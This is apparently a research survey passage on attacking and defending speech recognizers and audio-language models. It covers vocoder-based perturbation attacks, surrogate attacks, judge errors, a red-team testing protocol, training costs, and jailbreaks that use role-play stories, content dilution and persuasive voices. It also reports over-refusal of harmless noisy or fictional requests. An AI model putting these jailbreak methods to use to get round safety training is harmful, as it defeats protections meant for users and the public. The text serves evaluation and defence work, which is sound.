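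Another weakness is that Alexos and colleagues trained and tested against attacks that aimed for affirmative replies such as "Sure". A model could learn not to begin with such replies and still comply if the attacker aimed for a different opening, such as the first step of the requested instructions.

Some tests, including those of ROSETok and the four adversarially trained versions of Whisper-small, only transfer old perturbations. They don't cover the attacker's most obvious response, which is to compute new perturbations against the trained model.

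A test can also give the defense an unfair advantage. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a defense whose measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four comparisons or in none, depending only on which text the researchers put into one of its internal slots. A stronger attack would not have revealed this problem. In audio, counting the experiment by Djanibekov and colleagues as a working defense would give it a similar advantage, because it restored safe answers using the clean recording, which a deployed system would not have.

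### An attack that ignores the size limit

Adversarial training usually limits how much each audio sample can change, but two recordings can sound alike even when their corresponding samples differ greatly. If a steady 200-hertz tone has an amplitude of 0.1, delaying it by one millisecond changes some samples by almost 0.12, about six times a limit of 0.02, and no listener would notice.

Liao and colleagues use this freedom in their feature-vocoder attack, which rebuilds the voice instead of adding noise to it. The perturbed recording is

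x′ = V( E(x) + δ ),

where E is WavLM, a network that turns speech into features, and V is a vocoder, a network that turns features back into sound. The attack works as follows:

1. WavLM computes the features of the clean recording.
2. The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, whose overall length is at most 10% of that of the features.
3. The vocoder turns the altered features into a new waveform.
4. An undefended Whisper-small transcribes it, and the attacker uses the gradient to change δ so that the correct transcript becomes less likely.

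The last three steps repeat 50 times, which takes about ten seconds per recording. A second term in the loss penalizes jittery features and high-frequency energy to keep the voice sounding natural.

On 999 English recordings, the attack raised the undefended Whisper-small's WER to 75.4%. The four adversarially trained versions had WERs of 67.2% to 71.3%, only four to eight percentage points lower. Variance-tuned PGD, the most damaging earlier attack on these versions, had produced WERs of only 30% to 39%. Results in Mandarin were similar, with character error rates of 72.3% for the undefended model and about 66% for the trained ones.

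Rebuilding the voice doesn't by itself explain the errors. When Liao and colleagues ran the same process without the part of the loss that targets the transcript, WER was 6.6%. People could understand the attacked speech, and their transcripts had a WER of 5.5%. Ten volunteers judged 86% of the attacked recordings indistinguishable from the originals. In a small test, the attack still worked when the audio was played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a smartphone microphone. WER was 78.2%, compared with 7.5% for clean speech played the same way.

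These results don't disprove robustness within the size limit, because the attack isn't bound by that limit. They show that the limit covers only some of the changes people don't notice. Liao and colleagues also computed the attack without using the trained models, so an attacker with those models' weights could probably do more damage.

The attack has not been tried as a jailbreak, but related evidence exists for audio-language models. In *Codec-Robust Attacks on Audio LLMs*, Roh, Monteuuis and colleagues (2026) tried to make three models produce chosen sentences, such as approval of a bank transfer, from audio that had passed through ordinary compression. Attacking the waveform never succeeded more than 26% of the time, even though they accounted for compression when optimizing the attack. Attacking a neural codec's features, with the same allowance for compression, succeeded 85.5% of the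 time on average at moderate compression. The defense was compression, not robust training, but success again depended heavily on what was perturbed.

### Copying the defender's method

TransferBreaker assumes the attacker has the public base model but not the private weights. An attacker who knows the defense method can get closer to those weights by training a surrogate, a substitute model made in the same way. Nafez and colleagues trained one surrogate on audiobook recordings, whereas the defended model was trained on recordings of volunteers reading short prompts. They also trained a surrogate on the defender's own data, so that it differed from the defended model only in the random choices made during training.

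The table shows the WER of TransferBreaker's version of Whisper-medium, in percent, as the attacker learns more.

| What the attacker has | Polish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|
| Public base model | 24.2 | 21.7 |
| Base model and training method | 44.1 | 44.7 |
| Base model, training method and private training data | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| Private weights | 57.5 | 58.3 |

Attackers who knew the training method but not the weights could nearly double the error rate in Polish. A stronger attack, computed on six checkpoints from the surrogate's training, raised it only slightly further, to 46.4%. Keeping the weights private still helped, because even attacks computed on a surrogate trained on the same data produced an error rate about nine percentage points lower than attacks computed on the actual weights.

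The adaptive test also reverses a ranking in Polish. The version trained only on base-model perturbations with the latent penalty had the lowest WER under the simple attack, at 19.5%, so a developer who tested only with the public model would have chosen it. Under the surrogate attack, its WER was 56.6%, compared with 44.1% for the full method. Most of the full method's extra resistance to surrogates comes from its mixed gradients.

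Most of TransferBreaker's advantage over standard adversarial fine-tuning disappears under the surrogate attack. Averaged over three recognizers in Polish and Portuguese, WER was 43.1% with TransferBreaker and 45.0% with the standard method. Nafez and colleagues report no error bars, so this small difference could come from chance variation in training. Attacks on the defended weights did about equal damage to models trained with either method.

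In these attacks, the attacker tried to cause a transcription error of any kind. Nafez and colleagues did not test whether an attacker could force a chosen transcript, and they did not measure jailbreaks.

### What 66 recordings can show

Alexos and colleagues measured jailbreaks, using each trained model's own gradients to compute the perturbations. This is a much better test than only transferring perturbations from another model. But the attack closely resembled the one used in training, and the results depend on 66 recordings and an imperfect judge.

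After adversarial training, their larger model answered 47 of the 66 recordings safely, or 71.2%. The margin of error for a share p measured on n recordings, at the usual 95% level, is about

1.96 · √( p(1 − p) / n ).

Of 66 answers, 71.2% were safe, so the true safety rate under this attack could plausibly be from 60% to 82%. Ordinary safety tuning gave 32 safe answers, or 48.5%, with a plausible range of 36% to 61%.

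The two results differ by 23 points, with a margin of error of about 16 if they are treated as independent. Adversarial training probably helped, by between 6 and 39 points. Both models faced the same recordings, so comparing them recording by recording would be more exact, but the paper reports only totals. Even the least favorable pairing of the answers would leave the bottom of the range just above zero.

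Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The smaller model gave 22 safe answers when its adversarial training included 50 hours of ordinary speech, but only 13 with 150 hours. This drop of 14 percentage points is within the 15-point margin of error, so the extra speech may not have harmed the model, and there may be no overfitting or forgetting to explain. The larger model's rise from 12 safe answers with 25 hours to 47 with 150 hours is far too large to come from the choice of recordings.

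These margins don't account for variation between training runs. They are also too narrow if several of the 66 recordings contain the same question in different voices.

The judge adds another source of error. It found only 65% of the answers that people had marked unsafe, a figure known as its recall. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that really are unsafe, is not reported. The two figures give a correction:

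true unsafe share = flagged share × precision / recall.

Suppose the judge raised no false alarms. It flagged 28.8% of answers after adversarial training, so at a recall of 65%, about 44% would be unsafe (28.8/0.65). The safety rate would fall from 71% to about 56%. For ordinary safety tuning, the same correction would lower the rate from 48.5% to about 21%.

The correction can't be right for every model, though. The judge flagged 87.9% of the base model's answers, and dividing that by 0.65 gives an impossible 135%. Either the judge flagged some safe answers or it caught more than 65% of the base model's unsafe ones. The figures of 56% and 21% therefore show how much the judge's errors could affect the results, but they are not better estimates of safety.

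The comparison between training methods is more reliable than the individual rates. Still assuming no false alarms, the judge's misses could explain the whole advantage of adversarial training only if it caught unsafe answers from the adversarially trained model about 56% as often as those from the safety-tuned model. Nobody has checked whether it did, because the paper gives only one recall figure for all models together. That figure is also uncertain, because it comes from 100 answers, with four people each labeling a different 25.

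### When the judge becomes the weak point

Judges can also err in the attacker's favor. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges' verdicts with 6,642 human labels on answers from text models under attack. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average slightly better than chance. Another automatic judge had already flagged all the answers, so the set left out most of the easy refusals, and accuracy on all of a model's answers would be higher.

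False alarms matter most for attacks that make many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. The study found that Best-of-N benefited disproportionately from these false alarms. Hughes and colleagues had people check the flagged answers in their audio tests to guard against false alarms.

### A protocol for testing a trained model

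A convincing test of a robust encoder or a whole audio-language model could proceed as follows:

1. **Give the attacker full knowledge.** The attacker should have the weights, the training method and any steps that process the sound. If researchers can't attack some part adaptively, they should say so, as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does for one of its defenses.
2. **Run white-box attacks until they stop improving.** For jailbreaks, this means at least 1,000 steps, since Djanibekov and colleagues needed up to 800, with several step sizes and random starting points. Researchers should publish how the loss changed. They should also remove the size limit once. If the attack still fails, the search is probably at fault.
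3. **Vary the target and the size.** The attacker should aim for several opening phrases and for complete harmful answers. Signal-to-noise ratios of 40, 30 and 20 decibels would cover most of the range in published work. The test should also include added sound of different lengths and resynthesized speech, which these ratios don't describe well.
4. **Add transfer attacks.** Perturbations should come from the original model and from a surrogate trained with the same method on other data. If they work better than the white-box attack, the white-box search has failed.
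5. **Try attacks that need no gradient.** Best-of-N should run for thousands of attempts per request, alongside the same number of attempts with the unedited recording. People should try to break the model as well. In one comparison by Nasr and colleagues, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while a group of human testers succeeded in every case.
6. **Check the judge on each model separately.** People should review every answer that counts as a successful attack and a random sample of the rest. Researchers can then report precision and recall for the defended and undefended models.
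7. **Use enough requests, and report intervals.** A margin of five percentage points takes about 400 different requests. Even a perfect score on 66 is compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. Training each version several times would show how much of a difference comes from chance, and a request should count as broken if any of the attacks succeeds on it.

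## What robust training costs in transcription, understanding and computation

Robust training can make a model worse at its ordinary work, and it takes far more computation than ordinary training. If the bookshop's assistant resists hidden hiss but mishears more book titles, customers get worse service every day, even if nobody attacks the assistant. Most of the evidence on this loss of accuracy is the word error rate (WER) on clean speech, along with some scores on spoken commands and questions.

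### Why a robust encoder can hear less

The "f" in "fin" and the "th" in "thin" differ mainly in faint noise. A recognizer can tell them apart by combining many weak cues, but a small perturbation can change all those cues at once.

Suppose the recognizer measures 400 faint cues. Each averages +0.005 for "fin" and −0.005 for "thin", and typically varies by 0.05 from one recording to the next. A single cue gives the right word 54% of the time. The average of all 400 varies by 0.05/√400, or 0.0025, so it gives the right word about 98% of the time. An attacker who can lower every cue by 0.01 moves the average for "fin" from +0.005 to −0.005, and the recognizer gets the word right about 2% of the time.

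If the recognizer also has one stronger cue that the attacker can't change, and that cue gives the right word 90% of the time, adversarial training pushes the recognizer to rely on it and ignore the faint ones. Accuracy under attack rises from 2% to 90%, but accuracy on clean speech falls from 98% to 90%.

Random noise of the same size doesn't force this choice. If each cue moves up or down by 0.01 at random, the changes mostly cancel, and the 400 cues together still give the right word more than 97% of the time. Training on faint random noise should therefore reduce clean accuracy less than adversarial training with the same limit. Loud noise, however, can also mask the faint cues.

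### Transcription errors on clean speech

On clean English audiobooks, Liao and colleagues measured a WER of 4.75% for the standard Whisper-small and 5.70% to 5.86% for its four adversarially trained versions. That is about one more error per 100 words, or a fifth more errors. The perturbations could have raised the WER by more than this, because the comparison lacks a Whisper-small given the same further training on unaltered speech. Such training might have lowered the WER below 4.75%.

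In Mandarin, the four adversarially trained versions had character error rates of 5.22% to 5.87%, compared with 6.29% for the undefended model, probably because of a difference in training data. Liao and colleagues trained the four defended versions on the training set of AISHELL-1, a collection of about 170 hours of Mandarin speech. They computed the attacks with a model fine-tuned on the much smaller development set. They don't state outright which model scored 6.29%, but if it was the fine-tuned one, the defended versions had learned from more Mandarin speech.

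Nafez and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they trained every version of a recognizer on the same recordings. The table shows WER on clean speech, in percent. Wav2vec2 and MMS are speech recognizers from Meta.

| Recognizer and language | Public model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Standard adversarial fine-tuning | TransferBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium, Polish | 15.3 | 9.6 | 12.9 | 12.0 |
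| Whisper-medium, Portuguese | 22.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| Whisper-medium, Arabic | 38.4 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 26.2 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo, Polish | 13.4 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo, Portuguese | 16.9 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 12.7 |
| Whisper-large-v3-turbo, Arabic | 37.2 | 24.9 | 28.8 | 26.3 |
| Wav2vec2, Polish | 18.8 | 12.2 | 17.3 | 16.8 |
| Wav2vec2, Portuguese | 30.0 | 19.8 | 26.4 | 23.9 |
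| Wav2vec2, Arabic | 35.0 | 22.9 | 28.2 | 26.4 |
| MMS, Polish | 12.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 | 10.7 |
| MMS, Portuguese | 19.8 | 14.2 | 18.2 | 16.4 |
| MMS, Arabic | 34.1 | 24.7 | 31.0 | 28.5 |
| Average | 24.5 | 16.4 | 20.3 | 18.9 |

Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, TransferBreaker adds an average of 2.5 percentage points and standard adversarial fine-tuning adds 3.9. A developer who compared TransferBreaker only with the public models would see results improve by 5.6 points instead of getting worse.

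The increase in word error rate (WER) varies more by recognizer than by language. TransferBreaker raised WER by an average of 2.2 to 2.8 points in each language, but by 1.2 points for Whisper-large-v3-turbo and 4.1 for wav2vec2. Wav2vec2 has about 300 million parameters and the others have at least 800 million, so limited capacity may explain part of its larger increase, though the recognizers also differ in design and earlier training. In Finnish and Vietnamese, which each had only about two and a half hours of training speech, TransferBreaker raised Whisper-medium's WER by 1.8 and 1.4 points.

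Training against a narrower range of perturbations reduced accuracy on clean speech less. For Whisper-medium in Polish, clean WER was 11.0% with training perturbations from the public model only, compared with 12.0% for the full method and 12.9% for standard adversarial fine-tuning. This fits the example with faint cues, since a recognizer that has to resist fewer perturbations can keep using more of those cues.

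Raising the weight on the perturbed loss from 2 to 4 lowered WER under attack in Polish from 25.9% to 24.2% but raised clean WER from 11.5% to 12.0%. Raising the weight again to 6 increased both, to 24.8% under attack and 13.2% on clean audio. TransferBreaker's latent penalty, which keeps the encoder's output close to the original model's features, lowered Whisper-medium's clean WER from 12.8% to 12.0% but raised wav2vec2's from 16.4% to 16.8%.

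Tests on clean recordings also overstate how much transcription accuracy robust training loses for a company whose customers call from noisy places or over poor connections. Nafez and colleagues tested the Polish recognizers on speech mixed with a babble of other voices at an SNR of 15 decibels, and on speech compressed with a mobile-phone codec. The table shows WER in percent.

| Recognizer | Training | Clean | Babble | Phone codec |
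|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | Ordinary | 9.6 | 12.9 | 17.8 |
| Whisper-medium | TransferBreaker | 12.0 | 13.2 | 15.6 |
| Wav2vec2 | Ordinary | 12.2 | 22.6 | 29.1 |
| Wav2vec2 | TransferBreaker | 16.8 | 20.7 | 25.1 |
| MMS | Ordinary | 8.9 | 15.6 | 20.1 |
| MMS | TransferBreaker | 10.7 | 14.1 | 17.2 |

TransferBreaker raises Whisper-medium's error rate by 2.4 points on clean speech and lowers it by 2.2 points on compressed speech. For a company that receives only these two kinds of recording, the overall error rate would stay the same if slightly more than half of the speech were compressed. With MMS, it would stay the same if about 38% were compressed.

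Some defenses that leave the recognizer's weights unchanged do more harm to the transcription of clean speech. Olivier and Raj added random noise to every recording before passing it to the smaller Whisper-base, to mask any perturbation. This cut WER under an optimized attack at 40 decibels from 80.4% to 21.4%, but raised clean WER from 3.4% to 9.6%. Louder noise raised clean WER to 18.9% and gave less protection. Nafez and colleagues tried removing perturbations with a diffusion model, which adds noise to a recording and then reconstructs the speech. With this defense, Whisper-medium's clean WER in Polish was 23.1%, nearly twice that of TransferBreaker. An ordinary speech denoiser kept clean WER at 10.9%, but WER under attack was still 64.2%.

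### Understanding commands and answering questions

ROSETok's second training stage, which tunes the tokenizer on attacked recordings, barely changed its score on clean spoken commands but lowered its score by 3.6 points on commands with random noise.

Noise augmentation in the first stage may have hurt performance more. In smaller training runs by Zhang and colleagues, it lowered the clean command score by about eight points. It also lowered the quality of speech rebuilt from clean recordings from 2.89 to 2.57 on an automatic scale that runs to about 4.5, though it raised quality for noisy recordings from 1.58 to 2.30. Zhang and colleagues didn't train a full-sized tokenizer without noise, so the effect at that scale is unknown.

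Noise augmentation doesn't always lower accuracy on clean audio. *EchoDistill* reports that training an audio-language model to match its own answers to clean recordings raised accuracy from 59.33% to 62.94% on noisy audio and from 76.56% to 77.56% on clean audio. This method starts from a trained model, whereas ROSETok's encoder had to learn useful features and noise tolerance at the same time.

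Rebellion does not clearly reduce accuracy on spoken questions. At the four perturbation sizes Huang and colleagues tested (ρ = 0, 1, 10 and 100), accuracy on grade-school math problems (GSM8K) was 36.3%, 35.9%, 36.3% and 39.3%. Accuracy on biology questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, rose and fell without a clear pattern.

The drop in the biology score at ρ = 100 could be due to chance, although Huang and colleagues call it a significant degradation. The four biology scores are all consistent with a test of 310 questions, so the drop from 43.5% without a perturbation to 38.7% would be 15 questions. That is within the margin of error for a difference between two such scores, which is about eight percentage points.

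The balance between safety data and ordinary data had a larger effect than the perturbation. With standard reasoning training, raising the weight on the safety data from 0.5 to 0.9 cut math accuracy from 36.3% to 30.4%. Training on the safety data alone cut it to 18.1%, still well above the original model's 5.4%.

Alexos and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each answer was relevant to the question. The table shows the share of relevant answers under their strongest attack. The hours are the amount of ordinary speech used in training.

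| Training | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 150 hours | 78% | 53% |
| Ordinary safety tuning, 150 hours | 83% | 69% |
| Adversarial, 25 hours | 77% | 75% |
| Adversarial, 50 hours | 84% | 79% |
| Adversarial, 150 hours | 86% | 81% |

All 66 questions were harmful, so these scores don't measure whether the models remained helpful on ordinary questions. After adversarial training with 150 hours, 71% of the larger model's answers were safe and 86% were relevant, so at least 57% were both. Many of those were probably refusals. A high relevance score therefore suggests that the model still understood the question despite the perturbation.

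Adding more ordinary speech to adversarial training made both models' answers more relevant, but the smaller model gave fewer safe answers with 150 hours of it than with 50. A developer who chose the amount by relevance alone would have picked the least safe of the smaller model's three adversarially trained versions.

### Abilities that word errors and quiz scores miss

A transcript leaves out much of what a voice conveys, such as emotion and the speaker's identity. Whether robust training preserves this information depends on the training target. If a developer changes the pitch of recordings but keeps the same transcripts as targets, the training does little to make the encoder preserve pitch, which can distinguish a worried question from a cheerful one. If the encoder learns to ignore traffic noise, the assistant may be unable to answer a caller who asks what the noise is. Training the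 encoder to match the original encoder's features for clean audio should preserve more, because those features contain information beyond the words.

The clean-audio tests by Liao and colleagues and by Nafez and colleagues measure only transcription errors, so they would miss a loss of information about emotion, speaker identity, music or environmental sound. They also don't break errors down by accent. Some speakers could therefore lose much more transcription accuracy than the 2.5-point average for TransferBreaker, for instance if the faint cues that training discards matter more for accents that are rare in the training data.

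The available evidence on non-speech audio is mixed. In *EchoDistill*'s tests with Qwen2.5-Omni, the improvement was largest for environmental sound, while conventional signal processing remained competitive for music. Liao, Ren and colleagues, who left clean recordings out of the second stage of training, found that feature matching sharply lowered accuracy on clean everyday sounds.

Over-refusal is a more direct concern when the model is trained to produce refusals, but neither Alexos and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues measured it. Alexos and colleagues paired every perturbed recording with a refusal, so their model might also refuse a harmless question asked over a noisy phone line.

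Robust training can also reduce unnecessary refusals. The trained vectors that Mousavi and colleagues add to a frozen model raised accuracy on clean audio in six of nine combinations of model and test, and lowered it by at most 1.2 percentage points in the others. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the gains came with fewer refusals on clean audio. A handwritten instruction lowered that model's accuracy in every condition because the model refused to answer more often.

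### The price of searching for perturbations

Each step of projected gradient descent (PGD) takes about as much computation as one weight update, so training with K attack steps multiplies the computation per update by about K + 1. The smaller and larger models that Alexos and colleagues trained needed 30 and 50 steps, so each update in the adversarial epochs took about 31 and 51 times as much computation as an ordinary update.

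The whole run takes much less computation than these multiples suggest, because only the 6,600 harmful recordings need perturbations. For the larger model, one adversarial epoch takes about as much computation as processing 336,600 recordings without an attack (6,600 × 51). The ordinary epoch that follows adds 160,000, for a total of 496,600. Without perturbations, the two epochs would process 166,600 recordings, so adversarial training takes about three times as much computation. With only 25,000 ordinary recordings, the multiple would be about 11, although the run would take less computation overall.

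Nafez and colleagues measured the computing resources needed to train on about 30 hours of Polish speech, using one consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. All their adversarial training used ten attack steps.

| Training | Whisper-medium: hours per epoch | Whisper-medium: memory | Wav2vec2: hours per epoch | Wav2vec2: memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.42 | 17.2 GB | 0.14 | 18.1 GB |
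| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 2.91 | 18.9 GB | 1.00 | 18.4 GB |
| TransferBreaker | 5.20 | 21.7 GB | 1.80 | 19.3 GB |

Standard adversarial fine-tuning took about seven times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, less than the K + 1 rule predicts. One reason is that an attack step doesn't compute gradients for the weights. If a forward pass, a backward pass through the layers and the weight gradients each take one unit of computation, an attack step takes two units and an ordinary update takes three. Ten attack steps take 20 units, and training on both the clean and perturbed recordings adds six, for a total of 26 units, or 8.7 times as much computation as an ordinary update.

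TransferBreaker took more than 12 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning. Half of its perturbations use gradients from two models, which raises the average number of gradients from 10 to 15. By the same count, an update takes on average (15 × 2 + 6)/3 = 12 times as much computation as an ordinary one.

The K + 1 rule may be more accurate for Alexos and colleagues, or may even be too low. They trained only small corrections to the weights, so the weight gradients took little computation. If the encoder was frozen, as seems likely, weight updates could also skip the backward pass through it, but attack steps could not.

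For Whisper-medium, all four epochs of TransferBreaker took 20.8 hours, compared with less than two hours for ordinary fine-tuning. Nafez and colleagues also tried computing both kinds of training perturbation for every recording instead of choosing one at random. This raised training time to 40.5 hours but reduced WER under attack only from 24.2% to 23.8%.

These training times are manageable for 30 hours of speech, but they grow with the amount of data. At the same speed, TransferBreaker would take nearly two years on one such card to make one pass through the 96,700 hours used for ROSETok's first stage, while ordinary fine-tuning would take about eight weeks.

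ROSETok's own attack, T-SemAttack, is slower still. It takes 500 steps, and Zhang and colleagues measured 21.8 seconds of computation per second of audio on a consumer graphics card. The 2,000 recordings for the second stage average about 12 seconds in length, so attacking each one once would take roughly 150 hours. Computing a new perturbation each of the 64 times a recording appeared in training would take about 9,600 hours, so a developer would have good reason to reuse the attacked recordings.

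Rebellion computes one extra gradient per update, so its training takes only about 1.5 times as much computation as standard reasoning training. Neither Rebellion nor TransferBreaker slows the model down after training, whereas a denoiser or a diffusion model adds computation for every recording it processes.

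## Why spoken persuasion and role-play pass through a robust encoder

The extra computation in adversarial and noise-augmented training is used to make a model respond the same way when the sound changes. A bookshop customer who asks the voice assistant to play the detective in a novel's final chapter is using ordinary speech, with no change to the audio. A robust encoder passes that request to the language model at least as accurately as an ordinary encoder would, so the assistant may reveal the murderer just as readily.

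### The argument step by step

Feature matching trains the new encoder to reproduce the original encoder's clean features for every perturbation δ within the limit ε. The customer's recording has no added perturbation (δ = 0), so the robust encoder should give the language backbone the same features as the original encoder did. If the backbone revealed the murderer before the change, it will probably do so again, because its input is nearly the same. Adversarial training on transcripts has a similar result, because its target is an accurate record of what the customer said.

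The recording of the role-play differs in length and in almost every sample from a recording of the plain question "Who is the murderer?", which the assistant refuses to answer. Training the encoder to treat the role-play as a perturbed version of that question would therefore require an enormous ε. An ε that large would also cover the difference between "open the door" and "close the door", so the encoder would have to give nearly every sentence the same features.

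The encoder can't just remove role-play, because harmless requests use much the same words as jailbreaks. A child who asks the assistant to play a detective in a party game, for example, should get an answer. Telling the two apart requires judging meaning, which audio-language models do in the backbone, relying mostly on safety training with text.

If this argument is right, tests should show that models that tolerate altered sound well still comply with harmful requests framed as stories, and that the same stories also work when typed.

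### A comparison of ten models

In May 2026, Feng and colleagues published a comparison of ten models that is relevant to tolerance of altered sound. They converted 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test collection, to synthetic speech. For the semantic spoken attacks, a language model first rewrote each request. A literal attack keeps the request explicit and adds instructions, such as never to refuse. Narrative framing gives the target model a role and asks it to carry out the request in character. Content dilution places the request among unrelated, harmless tasks.

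Each of these attacks used one attempt per request, while the two Best-of-N searches, one over waveform edits and one over voices and languages, used 20.

Feng and colleagues also tested two defenses. The first, VoiceShield, is a classifier built on Whisper that blocks speech it labels harmful before the model receives it. The second is a cautionary prompt that instructs the model to answer harmless requests normally, including fictional ones, and to refuse requests for harmful instructions. The table shows average attack success rates in percent. The times cover preparing the audio, getting the answers and judging them, with no defense in place.

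| Attack | Tries | Seconds per request | No defense | VoiceShield | Cautionary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain spoken request | 1 | 3.3 | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Literal attack | 1 | 10.7 | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 11.9 | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Content dilution | 1 | 11.2 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
| Waveform edits | 20 | 58.5 | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| Voice, accent and language | 20 | 74.8 | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |

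One story worked more often than 20 waveform edits and took about a fifth of the time. In the 75 seconds that a full search over voices and languages takes, an attacker could try six different stories. The comparison tried only one story per request, so it probably understates what a persistent attacker could achieve.

The models always output their most likely next word, so replaying a recording would have given nearly the same answer each time. The rise from 7.1% to 22.3% under waveform edits therefore comes almost entirely from the edits. An encoder that completely ignored the edits would bring the rate back to about 7.1%, but it wouldn't change the 37.6% rate for stories, because those recordings contain no waveform edits.

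Results for individual models support this estimate. The table shows success rates in percent with no defense. Each model received 100 requests, so one percentage point equals one request.

| Model | Plain request | Waveform edits | Narrative framing | Voice, accent and language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 1 | 45 | 24 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 3 | 37 | 44 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 3 | 12 | 32 |
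| Voxtral Small | 19 | 40 | 86 | 66 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 62 | 5 | 55 |

Qwen3-Omni gave harmful answers to none of the plain requests and one of the edited ones, but it complied with 45 of the stories. Its tolerance of altered sound evidently didn't help against the stories. However, the edits were mild. Whisper transcribed a sample of them with an average word error rate (WER) of 1.9%.

Stories had the opposite effect on Audio Flamingo 3, lowering its rate from 22% to 5%. General caution probably doesn't explain the drop, because the model refused only 6% of harmless requests. It may have been poor at staying in a role while giving usable instructions, but Feng and colleagues don't examine this.

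The cautionary prompt gives the most direct evidence of where the failure lies, because it cut the success rate of stories from 37.6% to 9.7% without changing the sound or the encoder. The backbones must therefore have already been receiving enough information to refuse most of the stories they had answered. The prompt also sharply raised over-refusal, so it seems to have made the models more cautious without making them much better at telling harmful stories from harmless requests. In Voxtral Small, it even raised the success rate of content dilution from 39% to 50%.

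VoiceShield stopped nearly all the literal attacks and more than half of the stories that would otherwise have worked. It raised over-refusal to 30.7%, a smaller increase than the prompt caused. A system built on a speech encoder can therefore recognize some harmful stories if its developers train it to detect harm. Robust training doesn't teach this, because it trains the encoder to produce stable features or correct words. VoiceShield barely affected the search over voices and languages. Feng and colleagues conclude that it doesn't cover the range of voices the search explores, but most of the search's recordings were also in languages other than English, which may have made their meaning harder to classify.

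### The same story typed and spoken

*Now You Hear Me* (Yu, Jin and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether a persuasive voice makes a fictional jailbreak more effective. It used DeepInception, an existing text jailbreak that nests a harmful request inside several layers of fiction, where characters with authority give the instructions. A speech synthesizer read these prompts in a neutral voice and in five styles drawn from research on persuasion. For example, an authoritative style had a low pitch, a steady pace and firm intonation, while a friendlier one had playful changes of pitch and a relaxed rhythm.

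The table shows attack success rates, in percent, on the 520 requests in AdvBench, another standard collection. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded. The paper gives two figures for neutral speech and doesn't explain the difference, so the table shows both.

| Model | Typed story | Neutral voice | Best of five styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 44.4 | 48.1 or 48.6 | 57.9 |
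| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 86.2 | 84.0 or 88.0 | 88.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 98.9 | 56.2 or 80.3 | 84.6 |

Typed stories contain no sound, yet they succeeded between 44% and 99% of the time. Most of the weakness therefore exists even without an audio encoder. Delivery added to it for GPT-4o Realtime, where all five styles succeeded more often than the neutral voice on these requests, by 6 to 10 percentage points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the largest gain was under 5 points, and choosing the best of five results would produce a small gain by chance.

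A second set of results separates the effect of wording from that of tone more clearly. On JailbreakBench, plain requests in a neutral voice succeeded 1.0% of the time against GPT-4o Realtime and 4.3% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Putting the requests into a story, in the same neutral voice, raised these rates to 47.3% and 88.0%. Speaking the plain requests urgently raised them only to 1.6% and 5.6%, though tone did help somewhat when the text was persuasive.

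The 98.26% success rate against Gemini 2.0 Flash reported in the abstract comes from a stronger procedure. Yu and colleagues ran 30 rounds of a version of AdvWave that needs no access to the model's weights. A language model repeatedly rewrites the request, using tactics such as role-play and persuasion, and a synthesizer reads the result aloud. The success rate was 89.61% with ordinary speech and rose to 98.26% when they kept the most successful speaking style from each round. The rewriting therefore accounts for most of the result, and a robust encoder would still pass on each new draft accurately.

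Nearly all of these recordings were synthetic. In a test with human speakers reading 20 prompts, an authoritative delivery succeeded on two more prompts than a plain reading against both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. That matches the direction of the main results, but a two-prompt difference could easily be chance.

### Accents, emotions and speaking styles

A change of accent or emotion is an intermediate case. It keeps the words, as a perturbation does, but changes the waveform far more than any limit used in adversarial training allows. When two people record the same sentence at the same loudness, their waveforms are essentially unrelated, so the difference between them has about twice the power of either recording. Counted as a perturbation, that difference has a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of −3 decibels. TransferBreaker trained on perturbations at 22 decibels, which have about a three-hundredth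 of the power. Training within such a limit gives no assurance that an encoder is robust to a change of speaker.

Several studies suggest that these changes affect how often jailbreaks succeed. Feng and colleagues survey earlier experiments in which jailbreaks succeeded more often with synthetic non-native accents than with native ones, and in which moderately expressed emotions and changes in the speaker's apparent age or gender also raised success rates.

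Their own figure of 45.8% is harder to interpret because it mixes voice with language. The search chose among ten languages, and only 283 of its 2,000 recordings were in English. A hundred of those used the default voice, leaving fewer than two English recordings per request in a non-default voice. A backbone may also have had less safety training in Italian or Korean than in English. Successful recordings were spread across many languages, accents and emotions, but Feng and colleagues caution that this doesn't show how much each contributed.

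A developer could use augmentation to cover accent, age and gender fairly directly, by synthesizing each harmful request in many voices and training the model to refuse all of them. The training set would also need harmless requests in the same voices, or the model might learn to refuse people with a particular accent. Feng and colleagues warn that unequal robustness across accents and groups of speakers raises questions of fairness.

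Using a refusal as the target also avoids a timing problem with feature matching. Two people rarely say the same word at the same moment, so the fortieth feature vector might fall within "door" in one recording and "the" in the other. An encoder trained to match these vectors one by one would learn to confuse the words. To prevent this, the developer would have to align the recordings in time first, or match the model's answers instead.

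Augmentation could cover emotion and speaking style in the same way, but here the encoder should preserve the differences. The backbone should learn to refuse a harmful request whether the speaker sounds calm or desperate.

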